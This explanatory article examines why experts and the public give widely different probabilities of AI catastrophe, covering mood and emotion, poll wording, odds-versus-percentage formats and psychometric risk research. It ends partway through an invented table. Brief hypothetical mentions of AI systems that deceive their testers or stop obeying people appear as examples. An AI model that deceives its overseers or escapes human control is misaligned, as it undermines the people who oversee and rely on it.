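# How cultural mood and emotion shape expert and public estimates of AI catastrophe

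## How can an estimate be called biased when nobody knows the true probability?

Researchers, forecasters and members of the public have given widely different numerical estimates of "P(doom)", a common nickname for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

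Psychologists have known for decades that feelings affect how people judge risk, so mood and temperament may explain some of this spread. But to call an estimate biased, we need a standard to compare it with, and the usual one, what actually happened, is not available yet.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills a large share of humanity, kills everyone, or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. Suppose AI systems come to run most of the world's power grids, laboratories and armies, and then stop obeying people. If they kill everyone, that is extinction. If people fight to shut them down and win, but three billion die and the survivors have to rebuild, that is mass death. If hardly anyone dies and life goes on, perhaps comfortably, but the systems make every decision that matters and nobody can ever take the power back,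 that is a permanent loss of control.

Someone who answers a question about extinction should count only outcomes in which everyone dies. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which also covers loss of control but not a war with AI that people win. "Doom" has no fixed meaning, but it generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

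Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that a definition limited to extinction, though it sounds clear, is too narrow. People who worry about extinction worry as much about some outcomes with survivors, such as a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers, or an oppressive regime that uses technology to rule the whole world permanently. The wider definition is harder to apply, because people living just after such a takeover could not know whether it would last. A respondent who puts a number on permanent disempowerment is therefore guessing both whether people will lose control and whether they will ever get it back.

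The same people can give very different estimates depending on which outcomes and time span a question covers. In the project behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been resolved), gave a median chance of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their median was 30% for a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low well-being. Because the outcomes and the time span both changed, the two figures do not show how much each contributed, but either figure alone would give a misleading picture of what the sceptics believe.

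### Probability, likelihood, concern and priority

Polls differ in what they measure as well as in what they describe. A hypothetical respondent, Ruth, answers four questions in one afternoon. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. She says "unlikely" when asked whether one is likely or unlikely, and "very" when asked how concerned she is. She then ranks ten issues by how much they matter to her vote, and AI comes ninth, well behind rents and hospital waiting times.

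A newspaper could use Ruth's answers to report that the public is calm about AI or that it is alarmed, but her answers are consistent. An event with a 5% chance is unlikely, and so is one with a 39% chance. A two-way question would therefore group Ruth with someone whose estimate is about eight times hers. (On one verbal scale used by Grace and colleagues, "unlikely" meant 10% to 40%, so Ruth would have had to choose something lower.) Concern depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and Ruth can worry about a 5% chance of losing everything. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, they could not tell from the answers whether a scenario worried people because it seemed especially likely or because it seemed especially disastrous.

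How high a priority people give AI risk depends on what else concerns them. Ruth pays rent every month, and she may think her vote can affect rents but not AI. She could still agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", the opening words of the 2023 statement. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used that wording, as did an earlier national poll. Because a respondent can call any number of things a global priority, she can agree without moving anything else down her list, which a ranking would require.

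### Affect, emotion, mood and cultural mood

All four answers might reflect some feeling, and psychologists who study risk distinguish between several words for feeling that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad when you think of it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) calls it a "faint whisper of emotion" and suggests noticing how quickly the words "treasure" and "hate" bring up a feeling. The words "artificial intelligence" bring up a similar feeling for some people.

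An emotion is a stronger and usually shorter response to something in particular, such as fear at a video of an armed robot. A mood is longer and more diffuse, and has no particular object. A person can be gloomy all week without being gloomy about anything. In *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, Beedie, Terry and Lane compared how 106 non-academics and 65 academic publications distinguished the two. The non-academics most often mentioned cause, while the academics most often mentioned duration. Cause matters more for judgements of risk. According to *Core affect and the psychological construction of emotion* (2003), an emotion and a mood can start from the same raw state of feeling good or bad. The state is a mood until the person attributes it to a cause, which begins an emotional episode. People can't directly observe what caused the state, so they can attribute it wrongly. Someone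 who slept badly and then reads about AI may put their unease down to AI.

Cultural mood is a population's shared level of optimism or pessimism at a given time, and it shows in surveys on many subjects at once. Van der Bles, Postmes and Meijer (2015) tried to measure something like this in *Understanding Collective Discontents*. They asked Dutch students on how many of the past 30 days they had personally encountered each of twelve problems, including crime, fraud and the recession, and then on how many days the average Dutch person had. The students averaged about two days for themselves and about six and a half for the average person. Students who thought that other people met a great deal of crime also tended to think that they met a great deal of fraud and offensive behaviour, and a single underlying factor explained 57% of the variation in these estimates. Answers about the students'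 own lives split into roughly four separate clusters.

In a later American sample, people with a darker view of society were more likely to believe negative headlines, but how they described their own lives did not predict this. So a person can be content with their own life and still hold a bleak view of the country that affects how they read the news. Van der Bles and colleagues did not ask about AI, so their results don't show whether the same view affects estimates of AI catastrophe.

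Not everyone accepts that a public can have a mood. Some political scientists use the word to mean little more than a running average of policy preferences in polls. For *From 'I Think' to 'I Feel'*, Coleman (2023) interviewed twelve British politicians, broadcasters and pollsters who had used the phrase "political mood". Nearly all had to stop and think when he asked what it meant, and one Conservative member of parliament dismissed the idea as groupthink. Sceptics can at least check for a pattern across many survey questions.

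In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned what people think or know about AI, while only 4% concerned what they feel. Most polls therefore cannot show directly whether respondents who are worried about AI also feel anxious.

### Why the outcome cannot settle it

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days can later count how many were wet. If about thirty were, the forecasts were good, and if sixty were, they were much too low. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to check the estimates. If humanity is doing well in 2100, that won't prove a 5% estimate right or a 60% estimate wrong, because things with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. The outcome can only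 disprove an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

For some hazards, past cases can serve the same purpose as the repeated days of rain. Insurers, for example, have records of house fires. AI catastrophe has no such record and no standard method of calculation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, so each estimate rests on one person's judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the more careful attempts, breaks the argument into premises and gives each a probability. Yet it describes its author's relation to those premises as "unstable, subjective", and by May 2022 his overall estimate had shifted to more than 10% by 2070. Debate has not brought estimates together either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had specialists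 and superforecasters debate for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other by much.

An estimate can still be compared with the evidence behind it. An inflating bias pushes an estimate above what the person's evidence supports, and a deflating bias pushes it below. Bias is therefore a flaw in how someone reached a number, and it can be found before the outcome is known. It also means that two people with different evidence can give different numbers without either being biased. But different evidence explains little of the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun, who have had the same public arguments in front of them for years. Reasonable people may weigh the same evidence somewhat differently, but hardly enough to reach 99% and zero. At least one of them must be badly off, though the size of the gap doesn't show which.

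### Three indirect tests

Estimates can be checked for incoherence, because probabilities have to obey arithmetic whatever the truth turns out to be. A catastrophe before 2050 is also a catastrophe before 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. If Ruth says 10% for 2050 and 6% for 2100, at least one of her answers is wrong, and someone who knows nothing about AI can see that. Survey researchers use this check. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of whether and when people expect machines to have experiences, excluded respondents whose forecasts went down as the date moved later. This keeps contradictory answers out of the averages, but it also discards evidence of how loosely people hold such numbers.

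Groups can be incoherent too. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. The wording and context also differed. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Even so, a gap of about seventy years is hard to explain with evidence about AI.

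Passing this test proves little. A person who says 90% for 2050 and 90% for 2100 is perfectly coherent and may be wildly wrong.

**Sensitivity to irrelevant factors.** An estimate should change when the evidence changes, and only then. Suppose a psychologist randomly assigns a thousand people to watch either a sad film about a divorce or a neutral film about making furniture, then asks everyone for the chance of an AI catastrophe. The average answer is 10% in the sad-film group and 5% in the neutral-film group. The groups are large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, and neither film contains any information about AI. Both groups therefore have, on average, the same evidence, which cannot support both figures.

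If the evidence supports a probability of *p* percent, the sad group's estimate of 10% is off by |10 − *p*| points and the neutral group's estimate of 5% is off by |5 − *p*|. Those errors add up to at least 5 points whatever *p* is, so the experiment establishes only that at least one group is off by 2.5 points or more. If *p* is 5, sadness inflated the estimate. If *p* is 10, the sad group was right, and people in an ordinary frame of mind were too comfortable to face the question. If *p* is 20, both groups were too low, and the sad film brought its viewers closer to the truth. The neutral group isn't necessarily the correct baseline, because "neutral" describes the film rather than the accuracy of the people who watched it.

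The same thing happens outside invented experiments. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would be able to do every task. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities. The estimated date for an even chance was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. The researchers did not know which was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

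The test is hard to apply because it requires deciding what counts as irrelevant. A film about a divorce is clearly irrelevant. A news report about an AI system that deceived its testers is evidence, and an estimate that did not respond to it at all would be suspect. Most of what people see about AI mixes evidence with irrelevant emotional cues, as when a video sets a real event to frightening music.

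Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe, but the same forecasters may have answered questions that have since been resolved. The 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progressed faster than the participants expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Climate technology progressed more slowly than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists.

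People who underestimated AI progress may also underestimate the danger, but the forecasting results don't establish this. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. In the smaller project with the eleven sceptics, both camps already expected very capable AI by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). They disagreed about what such systems would do, and no resolved question tests that directly.

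### Bias in both directions, and feeling as evidence

Nothing in the three tests implies that an emotional estimate of AI risk must be too high, though people often use "emotional" to mean that. Van der Bles and colleagues expect that a cultural mood can be too cheerful as well as too gloomy. They cite Australia, where optimists about the future outnumbered pessimists by four to one in 2009, before confidence in the government fell sharply. Mood might lead a cheerful public to dismiss a real danger, just as it might lead a gloomy public to imagine one that doesn't exist.

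A feeling does not always bias an estimate. Slovic and colleagues see "strong elements of rationality" in fast, intuitive judgement, which people used to tell whether an animal was safe to approach long before anyone had a theory of probability. An engineer who has watched an AI system misbehave for months may feel uneasy about it before she can say why, but her unease is based on what she has observed. Someone who has just watched a sad film may feel much the same unease without having learned anything about AI.

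Feeling is a much worse guide to probability. Slovic and colleagues review evidence that strong feelings respond far more to the possibility of an outcome than to its probability. For example, the thought of winning a lottery is about as exciting at one chance in ten million as at one in ten thousand. If dread works the same way, it may be a sound reason to take an AI catastrophe seriously but almost no help in choosing between probabilities of 0.1% and 10%.

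## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Some of the disagreement between polls about AI comes from how the questions are worded, regardless of how respondents feel. In the spring of 2023, 44% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Soon afterwards, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) put a similar question to 2,444 American adults, and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely. AI had not changed enough between the polls to halve the danger, but YouGov had set no time limit, while Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years.

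Later polls differ in more ways. YouGov (2025) gave American citizens a list of eleven possible causes of extinction, from nuclear war to a zombie apocalypse, and let them tick up to three. In Britain, Rethink Priorities gave people three blank spaces to write in their own causes, a method the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, had already tried on American and Dutch respondents. The most recent figures come from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in which the American magazine The Argument reports its own national poll.

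| Who asked | When and whom | Question | Answers about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Spring 2023, US adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 US adults | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% moderately likely or more |
| Rethink Priorities | The same poll | The single most likely cause of extinction, from a short list | 4% chose AI |
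| Rethink Priorities | An earlier poll, US respondents | The probability that AI causes extinction before 2100 | Median about 15%, most common answer about 1% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | US and Dutch respondents | Top three causes of extinction by 2100, in the respondent's own words | 7% (US) and 11% (Dutch) named AI |
| Rethink Priorities | 31 July to 2 August 2024, 1,452 British adults | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | 9% named AI |
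| YouGov | 14 to 16 August 2025, 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of a list are "the most likely to cause human extinction", up to three | 16% ticked "Robots / artificial intelligence" |
| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026, 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| The Argument | The same poll | The voter's two top issues | 6% named AI |

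The highest and lowest figures for extinction, 44% and 4%, come from the same country in the same season. YouGov's 2025 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 40-point gap.

The two polls differed in both time limit and answer options, so nobody can tell from them how much of the 22-point gap came from each. A time limit ought to matter, and more of Rethink Priorities' respondents did expect extinction within 50 years than within 10. The wording of the options could matter too, because someone who would call a 30% chance "somewhat likely" might not call it "moderately likely". When psychologists had people translate such words into numbers, the answers varied widely. For "possible", the middle half of the translations could span 43 percentage points.

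Picking causes from a list is a different task from judging how likely they are. A woman might put nuclear war at 40%, climate change at 30%, a pandemic at 20% and AI at 15%. She is very frightened of AI by most people's standards, but she has only three ticks, so she doesn't tick it. Her neighbour might think that each of these is a one-in-a-million event but that AI is slightly less far-fetched than the rest, so he ticks it. YouGov's 16% therefore shows where AI ranks among people's fears, just behind meteors and just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis, but shows almost nothing about how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

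People were less likely to name AI when they filled in blanks than when they chose from a list. About 9% of the British respondents wrote in AI or robots, while about 17% had ticked it in a British YouGov poll in 2023. For climate change, the blanks gave the higher figure, 58% against 38%. Nearly everyone filled all three blanks, whereas YouGov's respondents ticked about two boxes each, so the blanks should have raised the figure for every cause, including AI. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses. Perhaps few people think of AI unprompted, but more find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or perhaps people do think of it but fear looking silly, and a printed option makes the answer seem respectable.

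Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll gives the second guess a little support. Respondents estimated, on average, that 18% of Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the 9% who said so themselves. The median estimate was 13%. People sometimes attribute to others a belief they would rather not admit to. But respondents may simply have overestimated how alarmed everyone else was, and Rethink Priorities could not separate these explanations.

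The Argument's two figures are compatible, since a voter can expect a catastrophe and still vote on something else. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI among those issues. So about one in fourteen voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. Rounding makes both rates rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had hardly any effect on whether a voter ranked it. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. Many who answered "likely" may also have had no firm view before they were asked, and chose it because it sounded about right.

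### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording appeared in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters. According to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, it put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Those answers look reasonable beside the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, which the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives as 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters.

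The institute then surveyed the same sample again, but first showed people the odds of ten events. These included a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which makes the latter a hundred times less likely than death by lightning.

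The median estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The test for irrelevant factors in the previous section applies here, with ratios in place of percentage points. If the evidence supports a probability *p*, the first median is off by a factor of 0.02/*p* and the second by a factor of *p* × 30,000,000, with either ratio inverted if it is below 1. The product of the two errors is always at least 600,000, so at least one median must be off by a factor of about 775 (the square root of 600,000) or more, but the experiment cannot show which.

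The second survey changed both the format and the examples, and either change could explain most of the difference in answers. People see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where the numbers mostly run from about 5 to 95, and hear odds in talk of lotteries and freak accidents. Someone who believes AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely could write "2%" on one form and "1 in 30 million" on the other, and feel that she had given the same answer twice. But the examples also made respondents think about lightning and the presidency just before they answered, and a person who thinks extinction is less likely than a particular baby becoming president has to give odds longer than 1 in 10 million.

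To separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples, researchers would need four versions of the question: percentages with rare examples, percentages with common examples such as dice and shared birthdays, and odds with each set. The drop might also be smaller among specialists, many of whom had settled views before the tournament, and among superforecasters, who work with probabilities as a hobby or for a living. Even a drop a thousand times smaller than the public's would divide their estimates by 600.

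### Round numbers, fifty-fifty and anchors

Most people answer in round numbers, and the smallest one they are comfortable using on a percentage scale is 1. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred thousand would have to write 0.001%, which hardly anyone does outside science and insurance. Writing 1% would overstate their estimate a thousandfold, and writing 0 would mean the catastrophe is impossible. The most common answer in Rethink Priorities' survey, about 1%, probably mixes people who mean one in a hundred with people who mean "practically never".

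*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) cites earlier work in which subject experts and experienced forecasters, like laypeople, often gave positive probabilities to nearly impossible events. In the mpox project, forecasters could not assign zero probability to any range of case numbers, and the logarithmic answer scale spread their forecasts far up towards very large outbreaks. This is a rare case in which the outcomes later became known, and the wide spread had accidentally improved some forecasts because the real numbers turned out to be large.

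Answers of 50% are hard to interpret, because people say "fifty-fifty" both when they think the chances are even and when they have no idea. Recording both as 50% makes people who don't know look alarmed, and it can raise the median a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people answer a question about extinction. Thirty say 1%, fifteen say 5%, ten say 15%, ten say 30%, twenty say 50% and fifteen say 70% or more. The median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%, as in Rethink Priorities' American poll. If all twenty who said 50% meant "don't know" and are dropped, the median of the remaining eighty is 5%. This doesn't show that the American public's real estimate is 5%, but a "don't know" box could plausibly matter that much.

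An anchor is a number that people have recently seen and that pulls their own answer towards it. The lightning figure may have worked this way in the odds survey. The tournament's participants also saw possible anchors, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. Specialists later gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, close to that 5%, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. The specialists might have been more influenced by the anchors, or they might have had good reasons to agree with the earlier estimates, since some of them knew that literature well. Giving a random half of the participants material with different numbers would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

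The way a question describes AI can sway people as much as the numbers in it. Monmouth University polled 805 Americans in January 2023 and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question that April, 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people picture something hostile, but its own poll also offered more answer options and drew its sample from a different source.

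A majority supported a pause in AI development under every wording, and answers varied less than estimates of extinction did. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour across versions of its question, one of which mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Answers about a pause may have varied less because people can say whether they want a policy without having to estimate a number.

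### Asking about very small chances

Even a neutrally worded question can distort estimates of rare events. Morris (2023), writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, explains that people normally treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but greatly overestimate its probability once asked to consider it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring a thing can disturb it. A poll about extinction can therefore only record what people think after the subject has been raised. This effect cannot fully explain the high percentages, though, because the graduates had to think about extinction on both forms and gave minuscule odds on one of them.

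The institute wanted to find out whether anybody can judge tiny probabilities well. It planned to pay top forecasters for accuracy, check whether their judgements contradict one another, and test them in simulated worlds where researchers set the true odds. It was also trying out a method from psychophysics, the study of how people judge things like brightness and loudness. Instead of giving a number, the forecaster says whether the risk in question is higher or lower than another risk, such as being struck by lightning, and a series of these comparisons narrows down her estimate.

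Comparing the risk with that of another event spares people from writing 0.001%, but the comparison event may itself act as an anchor. Researchers would have to vary that event at random to find out how strongly. A commenter on Morris's post suggested instead that respondents first choose a power-of-ten range, such as between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, and then give a figure.

This matters a great deal in practice because some advocates of precaution argue that, if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. The same reader objected that people probably write 0.001% when they mean something far smaller much more often than they make the opposite mistake. If so, the median estimate from such a group will usually be too high. That is plausible for answers given as percentages, but the odds survey suggests that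 asking for odds can lower people's estimates, perhaps too far.

A year after the institute set out these plans, its research director, Ezra Karger, was still cautious about the tournament's figures. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the figures might be too high or too low. But he thought they were useful, mainly for comparing groups.

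### A percentage that was not a probability

Sometimes a survey works as intended but its answers are misreported. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel of more than 300 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finish years of research in days or weeks. Later that year, the institute reported in its first results that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

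No official statistic shows whether progress was "rapid", so the institute planned to have the panel decide in December 2030. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of panel members would then choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is sure that 23% of members will choose the rapid scenario writes 23%, even if she is also sure that the moderate scenario will get more votes and so thinks the rapid one has almost no chance of winning. Her predicted share equals a probability only in the unusual case where she expects a unanimous vote and averages 100% and 0%, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

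Readers pointed out the mistake online, and the institute changed the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The question was about progress, not catastrophe, but many people base their estimates of catastrophe on forecasts of progress, and "a 23% chance" is the sort of figure they would use.

### Comparing like with like

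Americans' fear of AI appears to have either risen or fallen since 2023, depending on which polls in the table are compared. The Argument's 27% in 2026 is 17 points lower than YouGov's 44% but 5 points higher than Rethink Priorities' 22%. One pollster surveyed registered voters and the others all adults, and the time limits and answer options also differed. Even YouGov's figures for people who ticked AI on a list, 17% in 2023 and 16% in 2025, do not show that the share stayed about the same, because the first came from Britons and the second from Americans.

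Asking the same question in identical words to the same kind of sample removes most of the effect of wording and format from comparisons over time. If asking for percentages inflates estimates of small chances, it probably inflates them about as much in 2026 as in 2023, so a change between the two years reflects a difference in the respondents, who may have seen new evidence or be in a different mood. For the same reason, differences between groups in the same poll are more reliable than the estimates themselves, although the groups may use the scale differently. If one group says "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" more often than another, its median can be higher even if its beliefs are the same.

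Limiting how many answers people can choose can also create a gap between groups. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats ticked AI, but 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans ticked climate change. Democrats ticked an average of about 2.1 causes other than AI and Republicans about 1.8, so Republicans had more ticks left for AI. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and among the less likely to name climate change. The limit does not explain the age gap in the YouGov poll, where 21% of people under 30 and 11% of people over 64 ticked AI, since both groups ticked about 1.9 other causes on average. But each age group had only a few hundred people, so a ten-point gap is not much more than chance could produce.

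In the 2022 tournament, specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Both groups answered the same question in percentages, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the specialists thought the danger was greater. It is much less certain that either group would have given a figure close to its own if the form had asked for odds.

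## Why do some hazards feel worse than their death tolls, and where does AI fall?

Wording cannot explain everything, because people's answers do not follow the death tolls even when they are asked the same question about many hazards. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) asked 33 Americans to compare the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave 10 points to the least risky item and scored the others in proportion, so 20 points meant twice as risky. Nuclear power averaged 64 points and motor vehicles 50, although car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does.

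Many psychologists explain such gaps with the psychometric paradigm, a research method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues set it out in a 1978 paper, *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, which surveyed Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study, with almost identical wording, on 75 people recruited online from across the United States.

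### How ratings become a map

Participants first scored either the risks or the benefits of all 30 items, which ranged from swimming and food colouring to surgery and handguns. Then everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. These were the average answers for two of the items in 2013:

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
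| Timing of death or injury | Immediate | Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Known to the people exposed | Known precisely | Not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Known to science | Known precisely | Not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Newness | New | Old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Number killed at once | One at a time | Large numbers | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | Great dread, as a gut reaction | 5.28 | 2.56 |
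| Severity of a mishap | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

A driver chooses to drive and can brake, while people who live near a reactor may not have chosen the risk and can do little about an accident. Respondents' ratings of driving and nuclear power differed most on dread and least on scientific knowledge, so they did not attribute the danger of nuclear power to scientists' failure to understand it.

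Each of the 75 people had given 270 ratings, one for each quality of each of the 30 hazards. The researchers then averaged these across people, leaving a single set of 270 numbers. The rest of the analysis uses these averages to compare the hazards, so it can't show how people differed from one another.

The next step, factor analysis, identifies overlap among the nine qualities. A teacher with marks in nine subjects might notice that pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, while marks in French, history and literature go together. She could then describe each pupil with two numbers instead of nine and lose little information. Hazards show similar patterns. In 2013, risks that the people exposed knew little about also tended to be ones that scientists knew less about, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Hazards that people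 dreaded tended to be fatal (0.75), to kill many at once (0.68) and to be hard to control (0.70).

Fischhoff and colleagues found two dimensions behind such patterns. Dread risk is how uncontrollable and catastrophic a hazard seems, and unknown risk is how new, unseen and poorly understood it seems. In symbols, the method approximates each average rating as

rating of hazard *h* on quality *q* ≈ *a*<sub>q</sub> × *D*<sub>h</sub> + *b*<sub>q</sub> × *U*<sub>h</sub>

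where *D* and *U* are the hazard's scores for dread and unknown risk, and *a* and *b* show how closely the quality follows each dimension. (Ratings here are distances from the average hazard.) In 2013 the two values for "known to the people exposed" were 0.03 and 0.98, so that quality measures almost nothing but unknown risk. Involuntariness had 0.65 and 0.64, so it belongs equally to both. Together the two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the averaged ratings.

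With two scores for each hazard, researchers can draw a map. On the 1978 map, nuclear power stood far from most of the other items on both dimensions. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* drew on later studies with more qualities, in which dread also covered an unfair split of risks and benefits, and unknown risk covered harms that people cannot observe. Some studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

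When Slovic and his colleagues compared how lay people and experts ranked risks, lay people put nuclear power very high, while experts calculated its risk to be relatively low, according to the think tank Hot or Cool. The difference does not prove that lay people were wrong. A reactor that contaminates a region after forty years of hurting nobody could have caused a catastrophe at any time in those years. Someone who counts past deaths and someone who worries about a possible disaster are partly answering different questions, even if both call the answer "risk".

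### Thirty-five years later

People ranked the 30 hazards in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were near the top for risk both times, and food colouring and home appliances were near the bottom.

Dread accounted for 21% of the variation in ratings of the nine qualities in 1978 and 37% in 2013, while the share for unknown risk fell from 59% to 47%. Ratings of control mostly followed the unknown dimension in 1978 but dread in 2013. Nuclear power dropped to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, though people still rated it as extremely catastrophic.

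Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread and that better public knowledge may have weakened the unknown dimension, but their study could not test either idea. They also warn that neither sample was large enough for a numerical comparison of the two factor analyses, and the 1978 respondents were probably much more uniform. The stable ranking is therefore better established than the growing role of dread.

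In the 2013 data, perceived risk rose by about 4.4 points for each step up in dread and fell by about 4.5 points for each step up in how unknown a hazard was. Food colouring, whose risks were the least known to the people exposed, scored only 17 for risk, while handguns, among the best understood hazards, scored 77. These results run against the common claim that people fear what they do not understand. All 30 items are fairly ordinary, so the results don't show that unfamiliarity makes AI seem safer, but newness is a weaker explanation for people's fear of AI than it first appears.

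### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued for decades that the paradigm looks much more successful than it is. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* estimates that it explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk (a measure of how much people's answers differ). It calls the higher figures a "statistical illusion" that comes from analysing averages across hazards.

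In an invented example, four people rate three hazards from 0 to 10, first for dread and then for risk.

| | Swimming (dread, risk) | Driving (dread, risk) | Nuclear power (dread, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| Ben | 5, 1 | 7, 3 | 9, 5 |
| Cara | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 5, 9 |
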